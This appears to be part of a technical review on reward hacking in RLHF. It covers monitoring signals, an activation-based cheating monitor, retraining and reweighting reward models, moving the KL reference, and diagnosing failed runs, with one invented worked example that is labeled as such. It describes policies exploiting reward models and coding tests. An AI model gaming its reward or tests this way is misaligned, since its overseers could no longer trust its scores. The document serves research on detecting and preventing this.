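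Penalties can still improve results. Miao and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the change in energy loss from the reward. With Llama3-8B, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy on 51% of AlpacaFarm prompts and a policy trained with an ordinary KL penalty on 20%. They also penalized Mahalanobis distance. On Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 favored that policy over one trained with InfoRM alone by 39.2% to 16.3% on harmlessness prompts, but only by 28.2% to 24.2% on helpfulness prompts. The evidence of success in both cases is GPT-4's preference, because training pushed energy loss and outliers down directly, so low values of either would prove little.

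The strongest recent evidence against the pessimistic view comes from *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026). Ustaomeroglu and Qu built a monitor before any cheating had occurred. They had a separate language model write solutions that exploited flaws in a coding test, solutions in which an exploit was considered but rejected, and honest solutions. They fed these through GPT-OSS-20B, trained a small network to recognize cheating from that model's internal activations, and then froze the network.

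After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the model often exploited the tests, and the frozen monitor still worked. A token from a cheating passage scored higher than an ordinary token 99.5% of the time. Among 553 responses, the monitor flagged every one that the researchers' rules had labeled as cheating, plus 14 others. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about an exploit, so some of those flags were probably correct.

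That run did not train against the monitor, so it shows only that a detector can keep working after the policy changes a lot. In a separate experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the monitor to guide training. Cheating stayed near zero even when training lasted twice as long as the original run, and the model solved a larger share of held-out problems honestly than it did without the guidance. This suggests that a monitor can remain effective under optimization pressure for the length of a practical run.

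The result may not transfer to a learned reward model. The exploits were known in advance and even described in the model's instructions, but nobody has such a list of a reward model's errors. A sensible precaution is to keep at least one signal, preferably the independent judge, out of both the reward and the choice of settings. If the penalized signal stays low while the judge's scores fall, the policy has probably learned exploits that the penalized signal misses.

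| Signal | Extra cost | Warning sign | Blind spots and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Almost none | A jump or accelerating growth | Good and bad changes can have the same value |
| Response length | Almost none | Mean changes by over 30% | Longer answers may be better; some failures leave length unchanged |
| Perplexity and entropy | Almost none | A sudden fall | Both also fall in healthy training |
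| Repetition | Almost none | More shared phrases within or across responses | Misses varied but false or flattering text |
| Energy loss | Low; needs the policy's activations | A larger rise than in responses known to be good | Rises in normal training too |
| Reward model disagreement | Extra reward models to train and run | Growing spread of normalized scores | Misses errors that all the models share |
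| Stress tests | Rewriting and rescoring responses | Formatting affects scores more than meaning does | Finds only the weaknesses that the rewrites cover |
| Cluster Separation Index | An InfoRM and test responses | A sudden jump | Some delay; the published stopping rule can miss gradual drift |
| Mahalanobis Outlier Proportion | An InfoRM and test responses | 12 or more outliers in 512, twice in a row | Misses bad responses that resemble normal ones |
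| Independent judge | Thousands of judgments per run | A fall beyond the margin of error, twice in a row | Misses small declines and errors it shares with the reward model |
| Human comparisons | Highest | People prefer an earlier checkpoint | Slow, noisy and open to persuasive but wrong answers |

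## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Stopping at the right checkpoint preserves the policy's gains but adds none. To improve further, the policy needs a reward model that is accurate on its current responses. During training, these drift away from the responses in the comparisons used to train the reward model, even if the data set was large and there was no mismatch at the start. ("Using an off-the-shelf reward model or training one in-domain" covers mismatch that exists before training.) A team can retrain the reward model on its old comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble the policy's current responses, or it can pay for new comparisons. Most teams do neither. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations collect their comparisons once, from fixed policies.

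### Why unlimited data may not be enough

The clearest argument that more data of the same kind cannot solve the problem comes from Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It has four steps:

1. A team trains the reward model on comparisons between the starting policy's responses. As the number of comparisons grows, the reward model approaches the version with the lowest possible loss on those responses.
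2. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the reward model now scores a different mix of responses.
3. If some setting of the reward model's parameters reproduced people's preferences exactly, that setting would have the lowest loss on both mixes. If no setting does, the reward model has to compromise, and the best compromise depends on which responses are common.
4. From the second update on, the policy therefore trains on scores that are not the best available for its own responses. More comparisons from the starting policy only bring the reward model closer to the wrong compromise.

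Suppose the true quality of a response depends only on its length L in words and equals −((L − 200)/100)². Quality rises up to 200 words and then falls. The reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. If the starting policy writes responses of 50 to 150 words, longer ones are always better, and the best fit adds about 2 points per 100 words. A million more comparisons from this policy would give the same fit. When the policy reaches 300 words, the reward model scores its responses about 4 points higher than 100-word ones, although their true quality is the same. If the reward model were refitted to responses of around 300 words, it would subtract 2 points per 100 words.

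With unlimited data, a reward model that could fit a curve would not have this problem. Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, and nobody knows how much of their error comes from this kind of compromise. With limited data, even a perfectly flexible reward model makes mistakes where comparisons are sparse, so a fall in accuracy during a run could come from limited flexibility or sparse data. The old fit can't beat the best fit on the new responses, but the gap between them may be tiny.

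Ackermann and colleagues illustrated the argument with a toy problem in which the policy picks points in a square and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. The reward model soon became inaccurate on the policy's choices, and true reward rose at first and then fell. When they used the method below to refit the reward model to the policy's current choices every 200,000 samples, the third policy came close to the best possible result.

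### Giving old comparisons new weights

Their method needs no new labels. It uses importance weighting, a standard statistical technique for estimating an average over one distribution from samples of another. Let π₁ be the starting policy, πᵢ the current policy, and a and b the two responses in a comparison. The loss on that comparison is multiplied by

w = ( πᵢ(a) · πᵢ(b) ) / ( π₁(a) · π₁(b) ).

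A comparison gets more weight if the current policy is more likely than the starting policy to write both responses. People's preferences cancel out of the formula for this weight because they don't depend on which policy wrote the responses.

An invented example with three kinds of response shows both the appeal of the method and its cost.

| Response | Starting policy | Current policy | Ratio |
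|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 10% | 1/6 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Long | 10% | 60% | 6 |

A comparison between two long responses gets a weight of 6 × 6 = 36, and one between two short responses gets 1/36. Only about 100 of 10,000 comparisons from the starting policy are between two long responses, but these now carry 36% of the total weight, which matches their share among pairs from the current policy. However, a few comparisons now determine most of the result. By the usual measure of effective sample size, the 10,000 weighted comparisons are equivalent to only about 650 unweighted ones.

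The theory has the same weakness. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted reward model approaches the best fit for the current policy as data grows, but their error bound is proportional to the largest weight. If the largest weight is 36 instead of 1, the same guarantee requires about 1,300 (36²) times as many comparisons. With language models, each ratio is a product over every token in two responses, so it can be extremely large or small. Weighting also can't help with kinds of responses that are missing from the old data set.

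Retraining after every policy update would be impractical, so they worked in stages. In each stage they trained a reward model, ran PPO for 100,000 samples, and then made the resulting policy the new reference for the KL penalty. They also reset PPO's value function and optimizer. The first stage uses an ordinary reward model, so a three-stage run includes two corrections.

### Results on summaries and chat

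The main experiments used the Reddit summarization task of Stiennon and colleagues. The starting policy generated about 278,000 pairs of summaries. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model labeled the pairs and also served as the gold reward. The table gives win rates against the reference responses in the data sets. The last two rows are for a chatbot task with short prompts and answers.

| Policy | Start | DPO | PPO | Two stages | Three stages |
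|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The 6.9-billion-parameter policy was trained with GRPO instead of PPO. On summaries, the three-stage runs used as many training samples as the PPO runs, so the gain does not come from longer training. The whole three-stage procedure took 653 minutes for Pythia 1B, compared with 549 for plain PPO. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the Skywork model as both labeler and judge, the win rate still rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three stages. In a separate run with more stages, the win rate rose from 71.7% at three stages to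 74.4% at four and 74.9% at five. Diversity fell slightly on the chat task, where 20 Qwen responses to the same prompt had an average of 11.9 distinct meanings after PPO and 11.3 after three stages.

Only the first row is an average over several seeds. The largest gain, 28 points for Pythia 2.8B, is also partly due to a poor baseline, since plain PPO did worse with that model than with the smaller Pythia and much worse than DPO. The gains on chat are small.

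Another experiment varied the number of comparisons. The staged method beat PPO at every dataset size. With little data, however, DPO and a weighted variant of it did better than both, and the methods that train against a reward model outperformed them only as the data grew. This fits Melikidze and colleagues' finding that a few thousand good comparisons may be enough for DPO but not for a reward model. A team with so few comparisons should probably not start by correcting its reward model for drift.

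### How much of the gain comes from the correction

The staged method changes several things at once, and the ablations separate some of them. These are single runs with Pythia 1B on summaries:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value function and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Two stages, with one weighted reward model | 68.6% |
| Three stages, with two weighted reward models | 71.7% |

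Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The remaining 4.2 points are uncertain because win rates in the main experiment had a standard deviation between seeds of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three stages.

A stronger reason for doubt is that the "corrected" reward model trained on nearly the same loss as the original one. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of e^100 into e^0.1, or about 1.1. Their main experiments also capped the ratio at 10 before applying the exponent, so the largest possible weight was 1.002. A comparison that had become e^100 times less likely still got a weight of 0.90. They compare this flattening to taking a geometric mean of the token ratios, but for their 106-token responses, that would require an exponent of about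 0.01.

If the weights caused the improvement, larger exponents should have visibly changed the win rate. Without the cap, the win rate for two stages was 74.3% with an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% with 0.003, 74.3% with 0.01 and 72.2% with 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. These exponents range from almost no correction to a substantial one (at 0.03, a ratio of e^100 becomes a weight of 20), but the win rate shows no trend. Better targeting and greater noise may cancel out, but the simpler explanation is that the correction contributes little.

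Retraining could still help for a different reason. A new reward model trained on the same comparisons makes somewhat different random errors, so the policy loses the reward it had gained from the old model's errors. The experiments do not include a run that retrains the reward model with equal weights, which would test this. The theory explains convincingly why reward models go out of date, but without that run, the language model results are weak evidence that importance weighting fixes them.

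### Moving the KL reference by itself

A later paper tested the reference policy's role directly. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, never retrained the reward model. They only moved the reference to the current policy, every 200 steps, during training with a variant of GRPO. On the same summarization task, the win rates were:

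| Policy | Start | Fixed reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With Pythia 1B, this did even better than the three stages with weighted reward models, though the two papers used different algorithms and settings.

Five stages with a moving reference and a KL coefficient (β) of 0.3 reached a much higher gold reward than one long stage at 0.06, though the proxy reward was similar. It isn't obvious why, because in theory the two should end at the same policy. Each stage multiplies a response's probability by e^(r/β), so after k stages the factor is e^(kr/β), the same as for a single stage with a coefficient of β/k. No fixed β matched the gold reward of the moving reference. Lowering β in steps while keeping the original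 reference didn't match it either, although it did better than a fixed β.

The paper's explanation is that reward hacking often occurs at narrow peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the policy makes the score drop. If training continues after the reward has leveled off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a flatter area. In a Pythia 1B run, the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses fell along with the gradient. The reward model was fixed, so the loss fell because the policy had moved to responses that the reward model judged more accurately. Longer stages also gave better results in both papers. The reason suspected in 2025, that PPO's value function needs time to recover after a reset, can't fully explain this because GRPO has no value function.

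The proof behind this explanation assumes a policy that picks points in a continuous space, which language models do not do. A policy could also settle on a broad area that the reward model overrates. Still, a direct test supported the explanation. When Ackermann and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy had a win rate of 59.2% on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, compared with 52.8% under an ordinary KL penalty.

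On those instructions, moving the reference did not help much. It changed the win rate from 16.9% to 17.4% for the smallest Qwen policy, from 27.6% to 27.1% for the middle one and from 52.8% to 49.2% for the largest. Three runs of the middle size each used a new reward model, and moving the reference helped only in the run with the most accurate one, where the win rate rose from 38.5% to 42.4%. Moving the reference therefore seems to help when the reward model is already good, but not to make up for a weak one.

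Moving the reference is reasonably safe if an independent judge rates the current policy above the old reference and the reward model is still accurate on a fresh sample of the policy's responses. Otherwise, the penalty will keep the policy close to its own mistakes. The penalty coefficient should go up when the reference moves. The searches for the Pythia policies covered values from 0.03 to 0.10 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with a moving one. The KL divergence from the starting policy is also worth recording, because the divergence from the latest reference returns to zero at every move and so doesn't show the total drift.

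### Fresh comparisons in several rounds

The most direct way to address the problem is to collect new comparisons between the current policy's responses. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual loop: train the reward model on the comparisons, train the policy against it, then sample new pairs of responses from the updated policy for labeling.

In theory, even a modest share of fresh data can greatly reduce C, the factor that multiplies the reward model's error in the bound of Tang and colleagues. If all the comparisons came from the reference policy, C is at least 148 at 10 nats. If a tenth of them come from the current policy, on the same prompts, no response can be more than 10 times as common in the policy's output as in the training data, which limits C to √10, or about 3.2. In general, a fresh share of s limits C to 1/√s, but only until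 the policy changes again.

The most detailed experiment is by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they had a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy write pairs of responses to 1,000 AlpacaFarm prompts and a 7-billion-parameter gold model label the pairs. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty, which left the policy largely free to overoptimize. Most versions of the experiment used eight seeds.

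Overoptimization became milder with each round. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, average gold scores collapsed to below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth with all three ways of combining the data. The gains shrank after the third round, and a small gap between proxy and gold scores remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, and in every round the two drifted apart again at high KL divergence.

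Training on all the comparisons so far worked best, with the clearest lead between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the newest 1,000 comparisons or a constant-size sample from all rounds did worse. Since the best option also had four times as much data by the end, part of its success comes from the effect described in "How many comparisons the reward model needs". But the version with only the newest comparisons had no more data in the fourth round than in the first, and it still held up far better. This is good evidence that fresh comparisons are more useful than old ones, at least with data sets this small.

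Combining the reward models from different rounds, by averaging their scores or their parameters, was not clearly better than using the latest one. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the result of training on all the data. Both methods require running every reward model during PPO.

The Wolf experiment lacks a single-round run with the same total number of labels. Asghari and colleagues provide that comparison on a larger scale. One version of their experiment collected all its comparisons from the starting policy. Another trained a new reward model and policy after every 25,600 comparisons, about eight times for the full 200,000, and used the latest policy to write the next pairs. With the same number of labels, the version with multiple rounds reached higher win rates. They report that shorter rounds increase this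 advantage but require more computation.

In the most frequent form of retraining, the reward model and the policy both update after every batch of 64 comparisons. This used labels even more efficiently but did not prevent collapse, evidently because a fresh reward model does not protect against instability in the policy's own updates. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier algorithms of this type improved for a while and then "tanked". In the update rule, the learning signals for the two responses in a pair add up to zero. They added a small positive constant to each signal, so that training slightly favors whatever the policy has just written, and the collapse disappeared. A lower learning rate only delayed the collapse and gave worse results.

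Retraining on fresh responses also requires trustworthy labels. As a baseline, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama retrained the reward model on the current policy's responses with artificial labels. They sampled ten responses to a prompt, grouped those with the same meaning, and marked a response from the largest group as better than one from outside it. On summaries, the policy's win rate was lower than with plain PPO, at 57.1% instead of 62.9% for Pythia 1B and 72.8% instead of 80.5% for Qwen. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) retrains the reward model on comparisons between successive versions of the policy. Training on only those comparisons made the reward model slightly worse, which is another reason to keep the old data.

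### Where the policy should start each round

A team with a new reward model can continue training the current policy or restart from the supervised model. Restarting was the most robust choice in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover once they had overoptimized. They had also lost much of their variety, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a point between the old and new parameters gave steady improvement but did not fix the worst runs.

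Restarting the policy's training loses the computing time already spent on it but keeps the labels. It also suits a reward model trained on comparisons from all rounds, because the older comparisons cover the outputs the policy produces early in training and the newer ones cover those it is likely to produce later.

The staged runs in the two Ackermann papers continued from the current policy and still improved, probably because their policies had leveled off by the end of each stage rather than collapsed. Their KL penalties were hundreds of times larger, though on a different reward scale. A team should probably continue only from a checkpoint at or before the peak in the judge's scores. If it has no such checkpoint, or doubts the judge, it should go back to the supervised model.

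### When new labels are worth buying

A reward can stay reliable as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language model judged a 1.7-billion-parameter policy's answers to questions with known solutions. Over 100 steps and 25,600 answers, the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. The run was short and covered only checkable questions, but it is a reason to measure the reward's error before retraining the reward model.

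When one of the alarms in "Watching the run and deciding when to stop" goes off, a team can have people label about 400 pairs from the current policy and compare the reward model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on pairs from the starting policy. If accuracy has dropped from 72% to 60% while labelers agree with each other as often as before, retraining on new comparisons will probably help. If accuracy has barely changed, the labeling effort is better saved. If accuracy was already poor at the start, the drift is not the main problem. In all three cases, the 400 pairs become the test set for the next reward model.

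It also matters which responses are paired. If the policy has learned to open every answer with flattery, two responses from it will both contain flattery, and the reward model can't learn from comparing them whether flattery is good or bad. It seems sensible to build perhaps a third of the new pairs from one response by the current policy and one by an earlier checkpoint, though no experiment described here tests that proportion.

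None of these studies has compared uneven ways of dividing a fixed budget between rounds. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a team can collect 20,000 training comparisons over three rounds, the number of rounds after which Wolf and colleagues saw returns diminish. The limits on C assume that all new pairs come from the current policy.

| Comparisons per round | Fresh share in round 2 | Limit on C | Fresh share in round 3 | Limit on C |
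|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 5% | 4.4 | 5% | 4.5 |
| 10,000, 5,000, 5,000 | 33% | 1.7 | 25% | 2.0 |
| 2,000, 9,000, 9,000 | 82% | 1.1 | 45% | 1.5 |

The last row has the lowest limits but is a bad plan. A reward model trained on 2,000 comparisons may be too weak to improve the policy. If so, the team would use the next 9,000 labels on responses hardly different from the starting policy's. The first row puts nearly all the labels into responses that the policy will soon stop producing. The middle row is a reasonable default. It uses half the budget at the start, to train a reward model good enough to improve the policy, and a quarter in each later round.

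Each later round would then go as follows:

1. Take the checkpoint that the judge rated highest, and sample new pairs on prompts from the planned run.
2. Train a new reward model from the original base model on all the comparisons so far.
3. Test the old and new reward models on held-out pairs from every round. If the new one is no better on the latest pairs, keep the rest of the budget.
4. Normalize the new reward model's scores again, since its scale will differ, and reset PPO's value function and optimizer.
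5. Choose the policy's starting point by the rule above and resume training.

The source of the labels limits the number of rounds. Human labels usually arrive in weekly batches, and the team needs time between batches to train and evaluate a policy, so a six-week contract allows about three rounds. Labels from a language model don't involve this wait, and the results of Asghari and colleagues support smaller, more frequent rounds for as long as the computing budget allows.

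## Finding the cause of a failed run and repairing it

New comparisons help only if the reward model caused the failure. Software errors and unstable updates can also ruin a run, and the training objective can narrow the policy's outputs even when every score is correct. Each cause needs a different repair, so a team should diagnose the failure before buying labels or changing the algorithm.

### What each pattern suggests

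Proxy reward, the judge's scores and the training logs together usually point to a first suspect.

| Proxy reward | Judged quality | Other signs | First suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises, then falls | Longer or more uniform responses | Reward model |
| Rises | Flat | Policy has moved far from the reference | Reward model |
| Falls | Falls | Gradient norm explodes | Optimizer or software |
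| Steady or rising | Steady | Fewer distinct answers to each prompt | Training objective |
| Flat | Flat | Policy has barely moved | Weak reward signal, or a KL coefficient (β) that is too high |

The gradient norm is the overall size of the change the optimizer computes from a batch. A fall in proxy reward is a useful clue because overoptimization can't cause it.

A run can have two problems at once, however, and software failures in particular do not always produce exploding gradients.

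### When the generating and training software disagree

Most training systems generate responses with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and compute updates with a separate training engine. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in different orders. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two engines therefore assign different probabilities to the same token, so the policy is trained on responses sampled from a slightly different distribution than the one the training engine computes.

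The log probabilities from the two engines usually differ only by tiny amounts, but the differences can add up. If they differ by 0.002 per token, always in the same direction, a 1,000-token response is about seven times as likely under one engine as under the other.

*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four failed GRPO runs at ByteDance. The runs trained Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several turns using tools, with 64 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. After a period of stable learning, the gradient norm suddenly exploded and the policy collapsed. The usual fixes did not help. Some runs made only one update per batch, so reusing old responses could not fully explain the failures, and the team began to suspect the software.

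Four failed runs can't establish the cause, and the team has since limited the post's claims to the runs that support them. *LLM-RL Training Stability* (Lu, 2025), a summary of this and related work, reports that training with the same code could collapse on Nvidia L20 GPUs and become stable at once when resumed from a checkpoint on H20 GPUs, where the two engines disagreed less.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and compares it with vLLM on math problems. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the vLLM run began to degrade after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on a math competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a competition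 score of 0.534. Both runs used the same reward function, so it cannot explain the difference.

The same experiments show why a calm gradient norm does not clear the software. GRPO compares the policy's current probabilities with its old ones, and the trainer can either recompute the old ones or copy them from the inference engine. In runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, both options failed with vLLM:

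- **Recomputing:** Reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the KL estimates stayed close to those of the VeXact run. The spike in the gradient norm came later, and reward finally dropped to near zero.
- **Copying:** Reward fell to about 0.4 without a comparable spike in the loss.

With VeXact, reward stayed around 0.93. Further runs with other random seeds and a Llama model also favored VeXact.

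A direct check is more reliable than these signs. The team loads the weights that generated a batch of saved responses into the trainer, computes log probabilities for those responses, and compares them with the ones the inference engine recorded. The largest difference matters as well as the average. In the VeXact paper's measurements, the average difference was small, but for some tokens the log probabilities differed by nearly 1, which means one system assigned them almost three times the probability that the other did.

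Another check is to replace the reward model with a rule that cannot be wrong. *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with a reward of minus one point per token, so the policy only had to learn to write short outputs. Training failed to converge in exactly the runs where the trainer and vLLM used different numerical precisions. If a policy can't learn even this task, the team should look for the fault in its code.

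There are several ways to repair a mismatch:

- **Correct the updates.** The trainer can weight each token by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities, cap large weights, and discard responses whose total mismatch is too high. In the VeXact experiments, this combination came close to the matched run. The thresholds need tuning, and token weights don't correct for how likely the preceding text was.
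- **Make the engines match.** vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an open-source setup that gives identical results in both engines for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Lu puts the cost at a slowdown of about 2.4 times.
- **Make smaller updates.** *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that the size of the mismatch depends on where training has taken the weights, and that smaller updates suppress it. A lower learning rate may therefore rescue a run that has a software problem, so its success does not prove that the software was sound.

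Nobody has measured how many RLHF failures come from this mismatch. Most of the evidence is from math and tool use, where responses are long. The mismatch is a less likely cause in a run with short chat answers and a learned reward model, but checking the saved responses takes so little effort that it is still worth doing.

### When the objective narrows the outputs

A policy can also lose variety when the software works and the rewards are right. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the usual goal of maximizing average reward. They analyze a simplified policy that chooses directly among outcomes. If outcome i has probability pᵢ and its advantage aᵢ is its reward minus the current average reward, then over training time t

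d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

The expected update for each answer is its advantage multiplied by its probability, because the policy learns more often from answers it writes more often. Suppose A and B are both correct and earn 1 point, while C is wrong and earns 0. The policy gives A 50%, B 10% and C 40%. The average reward is 0.6, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.4. But A's expected update is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and B's is only 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the gap between their probabilities widens even though both answers are equally good.

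Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, but the equation doesn't support so strong a claim. If all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the ratios do not change on average. In the example, the advantages of A and B shrink as C disappears, so the drift slows. Random sampling can still shift probability from one to the other.

A KL penalty also works against the drift. Under the formula in "Setting the KL penalty", the probabilities of two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference policy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the optimal policy cannot collapse, because no response's probability reaches zero. This is true only in a narrow sense, since at a low β a response that scores one point lower can become too rare to appear in practice.

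The narrowing can be severe. In one of Sinha and colleagues' experiments, a policy moved through a grid to one of two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but eventually went to the easier one nearly 100% of the time, despite a bonus for randomness. The researchers also fine-tuned language models, with a KL penalty, on three reasoning tasks with many valid answers. Those trained with GRPO produced only 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers.

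Their remedy divides each response's reward by the share of responses in its group that reached the same outcome. If 12 of 16 responses give answer A and 4 give answer B, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for A and 4 for B. The remedy raised the three figures to 44%, 90% and 61%. It needs a way to tell whether two responses reached the same outcome, which is hard for essays or advice. It also does not work with PPO's learned value function. With a learned reward model, it might backfire by multiplying the reward for any rare response that the model scores too high.

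A reward model can cause the same loss of variety by wrongly preferring one kind of answer. To tell whether the reward model or the objective is the cause, a team can use both the reward model and the judge to score the kinds of answers that the starting policy wrote but the trained policy no longer writes. If both rate these lost answers as highly as the surviving ones, the objective is the likely cause. If only the reward model rates them lower, the reward model is probably the cause.

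### Testing one cause at a time

The tests below start with those that need no further training. The example run and all its numbers are invented. In it, an 8-billion-parameter policy was trained with PPO for 800 steps against an off-the-shelf reward model for general chat, and about a quarter of the prompts were questions about insurance.

**Rescore saved checkpoints with an independent judge.** The team compared each checkpoint's responses with the starting policy's on the same 400 prompts.

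| Step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 nats | 0.0 | 50% |
| 400 | 20 nats | 1.4 | 62% |
| 800 | 70 nats | 2.3 | 53% |

The 9-point fall after step 400 is probably real, since the standard error is 3 points. Proxy reward rose throughout, so the team suspected the reward model.

A judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward model can hide reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the same policies with two judges. One was a large reward model trained on the same data as the smaller reward models, and the other was PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data. PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking.

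Reading the highest-scoring responses also helps. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) used a reward model that gave a score above 0.5 to responses it rated better than a reference answer. Responses to about 90% of a large set of new prompts scored above 0.5. When the researchers read the responses, they found that many were worse than the reference, and the problem was most common and most severe at the highest scores.

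One check is to compare the two engines' log probabilities. In the invented run, these differed by 0.001 per token on average and by at most 0.2, at both step 400 and step 800. The gradient norm was also steady, so a software mismatch was unlikely.

The team split the results by each prompt's distance from the reward model's training data. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts end up close together. For each of the 400 prompts, they measured the distance to the nearest prompt in the training data, then sorted the prompts by distance into four equal groups.

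| Distance from training prompts | Change in proxy reward, steps 400–800 | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest quarter | +0.9 | +1 point |
| Second quarter | +0.9 | −2 points |
| Third quarter | +0.9 | −9 points |
| Farthest quarter | +0.9 | −26 points |

With 100 prompts in each group, the standard error is about 6 points, so only the change in the last group, which was mostly insurance questions, is clear. This suggests prompt shift, whereas an equal fall in all four groups would have suggested output shift. Distant prompts may also be harder, but comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts removes most of that effect. If the reward model's developers did not publish its training prompts, the team can split the results by topic instead.

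The team repeated the run with β doubled and everything else unchanged. By step 800 the policy had moved only 35 nats, and it won 59% of comparisons, the same win rate the original run had at 35 nats. The larger penalty slowed the policy's movement but did not change its win rate at that distance, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. This is consistent with a faulty reward model but does not prove there is one, because a KL penalty can also stabilize a run with other problems, as it did in Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs.

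**Rerun with a different reward model.** From step 400, the team continued training twice with the same prompts and settings. One run used the old reward model with a new random seed, and the other used a reward model whose training data included insurance questions, with its scores normalized in the same way. By step 800, the run with the old reward model had failed again, with a win rate of 54%, while the other run's win rate was 65%.

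If both continuations had failed, the reward models could still have been the cause, because two reward models can share an error. The team would then have needed a reward computed by a simple rule, like the one for brevity, to tell a shared error from a bug in the training code.

### Returning to a checkpoint and changing the data

The easiest repair is to go back to the checkpoint with the best judged quality. In the invented run, that is the policy from step 400, with its 62% win rate. Continuing from there with the same reward model would probably lead to the same decline. After a software failure, the team should go back to a point before reward began to slip, rather than one just before the gradients exploded, because in the VeXact experiments the updates were biased well before the spike.

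More data helps only if it is the right kind. The invented run needs comparisons on insurance questions, preferably between the current policy's responses. "Retraining the reward model as the policy changes" explains how to collect them. Extra prompts for the reinforcement learning stage do not replace these comparisons, as Hou and colleagues' PPO runs showed. When Shen, Liu and colleagues added 5 million prompts to their original million, the average test score of their smaller policy, with about 25 billion parameters, stayed at 37.7.

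Adding only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores, after normalizing scores within each subject, worked better. These prompts were harder and less open to reward hacking. The policy stopped improving at around step 2,000 with the original prompts alone, but kept improving until step 4,000 with the selected prompts added. Adding the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% gave worse results.

### Ensembles of reward models

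An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so that an error in one has less effect. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and the gold reward, and in some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. They combined the scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

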